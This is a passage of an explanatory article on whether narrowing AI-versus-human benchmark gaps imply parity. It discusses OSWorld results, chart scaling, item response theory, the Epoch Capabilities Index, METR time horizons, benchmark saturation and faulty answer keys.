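# Does a shrinking gap between AI and human performance mean the gap will close?

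## What does it mean to say that AI is closing the gap with humans?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let them compare AI systems with each other or with a human baseline, which is the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. AI systems often score far below the baseline when a benchmark first comes out. Their scores rise over the following years, and forecasters extrapolate from the rise to predict when AI will equal people. The predicted date depends heavily on the forecaster's assumptions.

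The gap between AI and humans is the human baseline minus the best AI score on a stated scale. For example, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 369 tasks on ordinary computer software, such as deleting one website's cookies from a browser, with scripts that inspect the computer afterwards to check whether each task was done. Computer science students who had never used the software completed about 72.4% of the tasks, while the best AI system, a version of GPT-4, completed 12.2%. The gap was therefore about 60 percentage points.

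A gap narrows when it gets smaller and closes when it reaches zero. Parity means that AI and the human baseline are equal on a stated measure, within a stated margin. The gap on OSWorld closed in less than two years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, put the best score of 2025 at 66.3%, six points below the students who set the human baseline. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the test. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

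So AI closed this gap, but only on these tasks and against those students. Someone who works in spreadsheets all day would presumably do better than a student opening the program for the first time, so the gap would have been larger. AI also scores lower on harder tasks. When the successor test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), appeared in June, the best AI agent (a system that operates the computer by itself) completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Each takes a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, while the original tasks took the students a median of under two minutes. AI's abilities at any one time also differ widely from task to task. Stanford HAI notes that a Google model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the top model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

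### How the familiar chart works

A much-copied chart puts many such histories on one page, as a bundle of lines climbing towards a horizontal line marked "human". Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew the first version, and Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* updated it in 2023 and gave the formula. The starting point of each line is the best AI score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Kiela and colleagues set that score at −1 and the human baseline at 0. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) uses −100 and 0. Adding 100 to that gives the version that is easiest to read, with the start at 0 and people at 100:

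chart value = 100 × (AI score − starting score) / (human baseline − starting score)

For OSWorld in 2025 this is 100 × (66.3 − 12.2) / (72.4 − 12.2), or about 90. Stanford HAI scales its own chart differently and shows the AI score as a percentage of the human baseline. The same four results then look like this:

| OSWorld result | Score | Gap in points | Start = 0, human = 100 | Percentage of human baseline |
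|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.2% | 60.1 | 0 | 17 |
| 2025 | 66.3% | 6.1 | 90 | 92 |
| March 2026 | 75.0% | −2.6 | 104 | 104 |
| August 2026 | 86.0% | −13.6 | 123 | 119 |

Both scales show AI passing people at the same time, but they have little else in common. The 0-to-100 scale also leaves out the size of the original gap. If AI starts 5 points below people on one benchmark and 60 points below on another, a gain of 3 points raises the first line by 60 points on the 0-to-100 scale and the second by 5. A steep line can therefore reflect either fast progress or a small original gap.

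Our World in Data also names each benchmark after an ability. It labels GLUE, a set of language exercises, "Language understanding", and HellaSwag, a test of picking the likely continuation of a scene, "Predictive reasoning". A reader therefore sees language understanding pass the human line, although the data are only scores on GLUE.

### The inference as an argument

Spelled out, the step from a shrinking gap to human-level AI rests on four premises:

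1. The measured gap has shrunk.
2. The measure tracks the ability of interest.
3. What drove the shrinking will continue.
4. Nothing holds the gap above zero.

Each of these calls for its own kind of evidence, and a chart of scores supplies only the first kind.

Scores can show that the measured gap has shrunk only if the tasks, people and test conditions stay the same, but these rarely stay exactly the same. Xie and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps, while the leaderboard entry for Claude Fable 5 allowed 100. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, and later 74.0%, after a new setting let the model receive screenshots at their original resolution. That setting moved the model from almost eight points below the students to more than one point above them. Chance also affects the scores. With 369 tasks, a score near 75% has a standard error of roughly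 2.3 points, and the human baseline has about the same. GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 points could therefore have been luck, but Claude Fable 5's lead of 13.6 points is too large for that.

Faulty questions add another distortion, though it is hard to say how much. Stanford HAI cites a review that reported invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks. The axis of its chart is labeled "Precision@50", which suggests that the percentages describe only the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark.

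Checking whether a score tracks the ability requires evidence from outside the benchmark, such as fresh tasks, other tests of the same ability or results in actual use. Kiela and colleagues published their chart in a paper arguing that models with superhuman scores did not have human-like command of language. The best models of the time could score above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no higher than 50% on questions that people had written specifically to fool such models. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to a *Nature* headline on similar grounds. She argued that the comparison rested on particular benchmarks, and that a benchmark's name suggests a broader ability than its questions test. A benchmark can also become less reliable over time, for instance when its questions leak into the training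 data. And because tests can compress differences between strong performers, a smaller gap in points does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability.

The premise that the drivers will continue is about how much further the causes of progress (computing power, money, data and training methods) can go. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, reasons from such causes. It reports that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. But it expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing, presumably because a budget can shift towards a new method only once. Extrapolating from the latest data points alone would not predict this slowdown.

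The oldest objection is to the remaining premise, that nothing holds the gap above zero. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any improvement in a program is progress along a continuum that ends in real intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon with every branch, but we know that trees have tops and roughly how far away the moon is. Nobody has comparable figures for AI training methods, so the comparison shows that an obstacle is possible, but not that there is one. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle was common sense. That claim needs its own evidence, as does the claim that there is no obstacle.

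If all four premises are true, it follows that the gap is heading to zero, but not when it will get there. Forecasting a date requires a further assumption about how fast the gap will shrink.

### Narrowing without closing

A gap can shrink every year and never close. For example, a gap of 5 + 20 × (1/2)^t points, where t is the number of years, starts at 25 and falls to 15, 10 and then 7.5, because the part above 5 halves each year while the 5 stays constant. A forecaster who has seen only the first two values and assumes the gap will keep shrinking by ten points a year will predict that it closes at t = 2.5. The gap is still about 8.5 points then, and it will never fall below 5. The forecast fails, even though the measurements were correct, because it doesn't account for the constant 5 points.

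The same two starting values fit two other futures equally well:

| Year | Crossing: 25 − 10t | Levelling off above zero: 5 + 20 × (1/2)^t | Approaching zero: 25 × (3/5)^t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | −5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 4 | −15 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | −25 | 5.6 | 1.9 |

If the gap crosses zero, AI overtakes people, as it did on OSWorld, but if it levels off, people keep a lasting lead. In the right-hand column, the gap shrinks by two fifths each year but never reaches zero, so the result depends on the margin in the definition of parity. AI reaches parity just before year 5 if the margin is two points, but never if it is zero. When the gap levels off at 5, AI doesn't reach parity with either margin.

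After two years, the curve in which the gap levels off and the curve in which it vanishes are one point apart, which is less than the standard error of a score on a test the size of OSWorld.

Actual progress is less regular than any of these curves. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a study of results in computer vision and language processing, distinguishes continuous growth, stagnation, and stagnation followed by a burst. The third pattern shows that a gap that has stopped shrinking may later shrink again.

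Economists faced the same ambiguity when they asked whether poor countries catch up with rich ones. Bernard and Durlauf (1996), in *Interpreting Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis*, distinguished a weaker and a stronger definition of convergence. Under the weaker one, two countries converge over a period if the difference in their output per head is expected to shrink. Under the stronger one, the long-run forecast of that difference must be zero. They showed that tests comparing many countries' growth rates test for the weaker kind, so a country could pass such a test and still stay poorer permanently. Most people who say AI is "converging" on human performance have evidence for the weaker kind but draw conclusions that require the stronger.

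### The case for extending the line

Extrapolation, which means extending a past trend beyond the available data, can still give the best available guess. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who earlier worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, argued for it in a September 2025 post, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared discussion of AI to the first weeks of Covid-19, when case numbers were doubling steadily but many people dismissed the danger because the numbers were still small. With AI, he wrote, people see that a model can write programs but still makes mistakes, and they conclude that it will never do the work at a human level, even though models could hardly write programs at all a few years earlier.

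The core of this argument seems right. Mistakes are evidence of where AI stands today. A system that is partway through a steady improvement will still fail at many tasks, so we can't tell from its failures whether the improvement will continue or is about to end. Anyone who expects the trend to stop needs to give a separate reason, and people who pointed only to current mistakes have often been wrong.

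Schrittwieser relied on two measures. The first is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff estimate how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fit a curve to an AI's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a given level, usually 50%. It had been doubling about every seven months. The second measure, OpenAI's GDPval, compares AI work products such as spreadsheets and presentations with those of professionals in 44 occupations. From these trends, Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match experts across many industries before the end of that year.

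On the measures he used, he was right, with time to spare. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professionals in 83.0% of GDPval comparisons. In May, METR added a notice that its tasks could no longer reliably measure above 16 hours, twice the length he had named.

A time horizon, however, does not measure a gap, because no human baseline sets an upper limit on it. It can keep doubling as long as there are longer tasks. To use it to predict when AI will reach "human level", a forecaster has to choose a task length that counts as human, and that choice again raises the question of what the horizon measures.

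A common reply to Schrittwieser is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that flatten at the top. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees but points out that we can't tell from this when a trend will flatten, and it need not be now. He recommends understanding the process behind the trend, which is also necessary to support the premise that its drivers will continue.

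Other critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, object to the scope of the forecasts. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised much of the technical work behind METR's graph but ridiculed a claim people were drawing from it, that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. Schrittwieser's argument addresses Marcus's point that models still failed at simple things like finding the r's in "strawberry", but not the complaint that a trend in tidy software tasks is weak evidence about messy work in general. METR largely agrees with that complaint. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. By an eight-hour task, it means one that would take eight hours for a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project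 before.

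## Does a smaller gap in scores mean a smaller gap in ability?

A score depends on the tasks as well as on whoever attempts them, and so does a gap between two scores. If one student gets 95% on an easy exam and another gets 98%, they may be nearly equal, or the second may be far better and have had no chance to show it. Educational testers handle this problem with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from passes and failures. Its simplest version is one formula:

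P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, two more raise it to 88%, and four more raise it to 98%. Each unit multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, or about 2.7. But the first unit adds 23 percentage points to the score, while the fourth adds only 3.

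Nobody observes ability or difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values of both that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. The estimates depend on each other, because a task is rated hard if able test takers fail it, and a test taker is rated able if they solve hard tasks. The method works despite this circularity as long as enough test takers attempt the same tasks.

### Equal steps in ability, unequal steps in score

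Suppose people's ability stays at 4 while AI's rises from 0 to 4 in equal steps. Every task on the test has difficulty 0, so people score 98.2% throughout.

| Step | AI ability | AI score | Gap in points | AI errors per human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 48.2 | 27.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 0 | 1.0 |

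A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two gaps will predict parity at step 2.1. At that point the gap is still about 9 points, and AI doesn't reach parity until step 4. If the forecaster redraws the line through the latest two gaps after each step, the prediction moves to step 2.7 and then to 3.4. Progress seems to be slowing down because the gap shrinks by 23 points, then 15, then 7, then 3, even though AI's ability grows at a constant rate.

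At step 3, AI still has a quarter of the gap in ability to close, and it makes about 2.6 times as many mistakes as people do (47 in a thousand tasks, compared with 18), even though the gap in scores looks almost closed.

Whether 2.9 points is a small gap depends on how the number is used. If a company has exactly these tasks to do and each mistake costs it $10, the gap in points is the right measure, because AI's 29 extra mistakes per thousand tasks would cost the company $290. Percentage points are misleading only when someone uses them to infer how much AI still has to improve, or how it would do on other tasks.

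### The mix of easy and hard tasks

If only the test changes, so that every task has difficulty 4, the same people score 50%, while the AI's score rises from 1.8% to 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and finally 50%. A third test has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks.

| Difficulty of tasks | Gap at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Parity predicted from first two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
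| All 0 | 48.2 | 25.1 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 0 | Step 2.1 |
| All 4 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 38.1 | 23.1 | 0 | Step 16.4 |
| Half 0, half 4 | 48.2 | 35.2 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 0 | Step 3.7 |

All three tests start with the same gap and measure the same progress. On the easy test, AI seems to improve quickly and then stall, while on the hard test it seems to be stuck until it suddenly catches up. The line is nearly straight only on the mixed test, and the forecast there is about right.

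A straight line on a benchmark chart can come from steady progress on tasks whose difficulty is spread fairly evenly, or from uneven progress that the spread of difficulty happens to hide. Benchmark designers choose tasks that they can write and mark, and that are neither trivial nor impossible for current systems. They rarely choose tasks to make the line straight. Many of the tasks may also depend on the same skill. On a test of 300 mathematics problems, a model could gain 20 percentage points by becoming much better at mathematics, or by learning one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

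### Why most scores lack natural units

Converting each score into the logarithm of its odds fixes the worked example, but only because the example assumed equal steps on that scale. On the easy test, the AI scores become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the human score becomes 4, so a line through the first two gaps correctly predicts parity at step 4.

The ability scale is itself a choice. If we define "strength" as e^ability, the formula becomes strength / (strength + e^difficulty), which gives exactly the same chance of success on every task. AI's strength rises from 1 to 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6, while people's stays at 54.6, so the gap goes from 53.6 to 51.9, 47.2, 34.5 and 0. A line through the first two gaps predicts parity at about step 31. At step 1, AI has closed 48% of the gap in points, 25% in ability and 3% in strength. No test result could show which scale is the true one, because they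 all predict the same passes and failures.

All the scales show the same side ahead, and all show AI drawing level at step 4. They differ on how large the gap is, whether progress is speeding up and how much is left.

Most benchmark scores lack natural units. Ten more points on a collection of tasks need not be the same amount of ability at every starting score, whereas ten more metres is the same distance wherever it starts. Benchmarks can support claims that one system is better than another at something, or that AI can now do something it couldn't do last year, but they are poor evidence for claims such as "AI is halfway to human level" or "progress has slowed". Some measures do have natural units, such as the money an AI earns or the hours it saves somebody, but even these need not be proportional to the ability of interest, just as typing twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as good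 a secretary.

The choice between points and log-odds matters more on some benchmarks than on others. By 2025, AI had closed 90% of the original gap on OSWorld by either measure. The two results match because the human baseline, 72.4%, was well below the scores near 100% where the curve flattens. With a baseline of 98%, they would have differed widely.

Researchers had reported that the gap in reading scores between Black and white children in American schools grows in the first years of school. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, pointed out that the scores are only ordinal, meaning that they rank children but don't measure the distances between them. They applied transformations that stretch some parts of the scale and compress others but leave every child's rank unchanged. Plausible transformations reversed the growth of the gap in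 one of the two national surveys they used and greatly reduced it in the other. The trend therefore depended on the choice of scale, which the data could not settle.

Bond and Lang later tried to settle this with outside information. *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2018) replaces each score in each grade with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed, so a difference on this scale is a difference in average later education. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school, and socioeconomic differences explained most or all of the gap itself. But these results are about later education, which is related to reading ability but isn't the same thing.

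Two well-known measures of AI progress are designed to avoid the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory without an outside anchor, and METR's time horizon is anchored to the time people need for a task.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to follow AI over a longer period than any one benchmark can cover, since tests soon run out of tasks that are hard enough. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula, where σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + e^−x):

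score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

This is the earlier formula applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, with a slope added for each benchmark. The slope is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty. If two models never took the same benchmark, the fit links them through other models that took both of their benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force the estimated capabilities to rise over time.

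The data do not determine the scale's zero or unit, because the model fits equally well if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit with WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. The published index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

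Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of how slopes distort raw scores. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have an estimated difficulty of about 145. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a gain more than twice as large.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a jump of 10 points should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the index, although other things people care about need not rise in proportion. Using the index seems better than comparing raw points across benchmarks. But its equal intervals come from assuming that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. One could equally well convert the index to a strength scale, on which its roughly straight upward line would become an exponential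 curve.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any questions. Designers also write new tests with the latest models in mind. If new benchmarks concentrate on the skills that companies are training, the index may rise faster for that reason alone.

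The index also doesn't include people, so it can't show a gap between them and AI unless somebody adds them. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups, from average people to committees of experts. One scale wasn't enough to rank both people and AI models, because most people do almost perfectly on puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

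The analysis therefore gives every person and AI model a separate score for each of four abilities. As of late August 2026, the best AI was ahead of all the human groups on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, it had probably passed average people but was still behind experts. These estimates are shaky, since the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark, and four of the ten runs of the analysis still put average people ahead on the puzzles. But whatever the exact estimates, more than one scale is needed, because AI can be ahead of people on one ability and behind on another, and an average of the two gaps may not describe either one accurately.

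### Measuring AI in human time

METR's time horizon starts from the same statistics and ties them to something familiar. For each AI, METR fits the formula

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h and β are numbers that the fit chooses for that AI. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours if β is 1, but only half an hour if β is 0.5.

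In terms of item response theory, log h is the ability and log t is the difficulty. If β is 1, h itself is the strength scale from the worked example. Choosing between hours and their logarithm is therefore the same choice as before, and progress that looks steady on the log scale can look explosive in hours. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicted the logarithm of its time horizon quite well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They estimated that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year, which by their conversion formula multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

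Equal increases in hours probably don't represent equal increases in ability. If they did, a doubling from 6 to 12 hours would be as large an advance as everything from the first computers up to the 6-hour model, which is hard to believe. The time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, in which case each doubling would be an equal step in difficulty. Hours may still be the better unit for estimating how much paid work an AI could take over.

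The anchor also has to be measured, which is difficult. METR times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or has a researcher estimate the time if no attempt succeeds. Its analysis suggests that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With only about 230 tasks, the confidence interval for an AI's horizon often extends a factor of two in either direction, mainly because a different set of tasks would have given a different result.

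The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It then changed the data to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, including some the model had failed. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

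### Is every tenfold jump the same size?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. If so, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks takes the same gain in ability as going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's data, which cover 228 software tasks and 26 AIs.

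They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a curve that could bend but never fall. Their fuller model starts with the difficulty the curve predicts from a task's length, then adds one adjustment for the family of similar tasks it belongs to and another for the task itself. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task to have the same outcome, so eight attempts carry much less information than eight independent ones would.

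The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. A slight gain in ability can therefore extend an AI's horizon across most of the 2-to-30-minute range. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both multiply the horizon by ten and look the same size on METR's chart.

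To check that the bend wasn't just a better fit to noise, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the results on the tasks left out. Their predictions were more accurate than those from a version of METR's formula on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual AIs, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the pooled results.

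Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart, and one of their results partly supports it. When they plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them into minutes, and rescaled them to fit the chart, the points almost coincided with METR's (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability on these tasks, even where they are an unreliable measure of minutes. That unreliability is not a problem for comparing models, but it matters for forecasting when AI will manage tasks of a given length.

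The conversion is least certain for long tasks, where the most dramatic forecasts are. The longest task in these data takes about 30 hours, so forecasts about month-long projects depend on difficulty continuing to rise with the logarithm of time well beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect this in advance, and think the curve could just as well become flat or steep again. The link between time and difficulty can also be weak from the start. They cite an earlier METR study of video-understanding tasks, in which human time was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

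METR has since begun to extend the range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest evaluations. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These could help show how difficulty rises with human time beyond the old range. But errors in the estimated times would make the curve less accurate, and forecasts about still longer projects would again have to extrapolate from it.

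## What happens to the gap near the top of a test?

A ceiling effect occurs when a test can't score strong performers any higher, which shrinks the differences between their scores. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score near the attainable maximum and their scores no longer show which is better.

### Saturation, stagnation and the human score

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. On a saturated benchmark, the top systems have nearly equal scores close to the maximum, so even a much better model could hardly raise the score. On a stagnant benchmark, the top scores are also nearly equal, but well below the maximum. If the five best models all solve about 30% of a set of problems, for example, a new training method may start the scores rising again.

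Neither condition depends on how well people do. On OSWorld, AI scores kept rising well past the students', so the test could still separate better models from worse ones. A benchmark can also saturate just below the human baseline. If people score 99% and the best models all score 98%, people are still ahead, but the models have little room to improve.

### A survey of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied how common saturation is in 60 well-known text benchmarks, which they selected rather than sampled at random. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 documents that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five documents and added others from widely cited papers. They left out benchmarks that used images, had unclear scoring or lacked recent results, and then searched for more of the types they were short of, such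 as multilingual tests.

For each benchmark, they compared the best model's score with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models tie, and it approaches 0 as the spread between them grows beyond what chance would explain. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high and one of at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

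The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how one estimates the standard error. Normally it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. A few benchmarks in the sample had hundreds of thousands of questions, which would have made their standard errors tiny, so Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 92%, their method counts only 20 questions and gives an index of 0.86, which is high. Counting all 400 gives 0.05, which is low.

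When the study used the full number of questions on its own sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. Their order from least to most saturated changed much less (the rank correlation was 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of the maximum, so they used the best observed score, which the top model always reaches. Five models that scored between 28% and 30% on a 400-question test would get an index of 0.98. A high index can therefore mean stagnation, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge.

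### Which designs last longer

Akhtar and colleagues found that 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years. That difference could be due to chance, but when they analysed all the recorded properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

| Design feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
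|---|---|---|
| More questions | All 60 | Less saturation |
| Questions curated by experts | Compared at similar ages | Less saturation |
| Private test questions | 4 private, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No clear difference |
| Questions not built from templates | 46 without templates, 14 with | No significant difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturation, but explained by their younger age |

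The advantage of larger tests is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Still, a longer test can detect smaller differences. The result for private questions is weak evidence, since a comparison with only four private benchmarks could easily miss a real effect. But secrecy plausibly offers limited protection, because it stops a model from memorising the answers but doesn't stop developers from training models to be good at that type of question.

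### False stalls and false parity

A ceiling can lead a forecaster to make two opposite mistakes. Both can occur in a single example from item response theory, in which the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. Suppose people have an ability of 8 and AI has an ability of 6.

| | Ability | Easy tasks (difficulty 0) | Hard tasks (difficulty 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 99.97% | 73% |
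| AI this year | 6 | 99.75% | 27% |
| AI next year | 8 | 99.97% | 73% |

On a test of 200 easy tasks, people make 0.07 mistakes on average and this year's AI makes 0.5, so most likely both get full marks. A forecaster who sees only this test will conclude that AI has caught up, although people are still far ahead on hard tasks. Over the next year, AI does close the gap, but its expected score on the easy test rises by only 0.2 percentage points, so the forecaster concludes that progress has stalled.

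Something like the false stall happened in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the best score on ImageNet, a test of classifying images, was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. Most of the roughly 50 benchmarks it examined showed minimal progress. Judged by these scores alone, AI had almost stopped improving, but ChatGPT was released at the end of that year. However, many of the scores were between 80% and 90%, so some of the benchmarks may have been stagnant rather than saturated.

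Full marks sometimes mean that AI has mastered a task. If a test covers everything that matters about a narrow skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, a harder test would not reveal a hidden difference. Akhtar and colleagues therefore treat saturation as neutral in itself, but as a problem when people use the test to draw conclusions about harder tasks.

### Wrong answer keys

The highest achievable score on a test is often below 100%, because some official answers are wrong. If a test has 200 questions and the answer key is wrong on six of them, someone who knows every answer will score 97%.

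Now suppose that two AI systems both score 95% on this test. Each was marked wrong on ten questions, six of them because of errors in the answer key, so each made only four real mistakes. If they made those mistakes on the same four questions, no question separates them. If they made them on four different questions each, eight questions separate them, four in favour of each system, and the other 192 give no information about which is better.

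Even a perfect system would be hard to recognise on a 200-question test if 3% of the answer key were wrong. It would score 97% and beat a 95% system on four questions. If two equally good systems differed on four questions, all four would favour the same system one time in eight (2 × (1/2)^4), so luck could easily explain the result. With 300 questions and the same rate of errors in the key, the perfect system would win on six questions, and the probability of such a one-sided result by luck would fall to 1 in 32. With 1,000 questions, it would win on 20, and luck would no longer be a serious explanation.

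Errors in the answer key barely change the gap in points if AI and people take the same test. If people know 99% of the answers and AI knows 95%, a key that is wrong on 3% of questions gives them scores of about 96.0% and 92.2%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to just under 4. But AI appears to make about twice as many mistakes as people, when it really makes five times as many.

The measured gap is misleading if the human baseline wasn't scored with the same answer key as the AI. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, an AI that answers every question correctly will score 97%. A forecaster who assumes that experts would score 100% will then find a three-point gap that even a perfect AI couldn't close. A system that scores above 97% must have given some of the key's wrong answers. It may have seen the key in its training data, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

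Faulty scoring affects programming tests too. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Many of the tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. In the survey of 60 benchmarks, the 40 with documented quality problems were more saturated than the other 20. But they were also almost two years older on average, so people have had longer to find faults in them.

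A few bad tasks matter more when the success rate of interest is higher. In a January note, METR (2026) describes a suite with so many broken or mislabelled tasks that scores can't rise above 98%. No task would then be short enough for a model to have a 99% chance of success, so every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero.

### How METR ran out of hard tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but the longest task in any test set still limits how long a horizon the test can measure. To find the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs some tasks that the AI can do and some that it can't.

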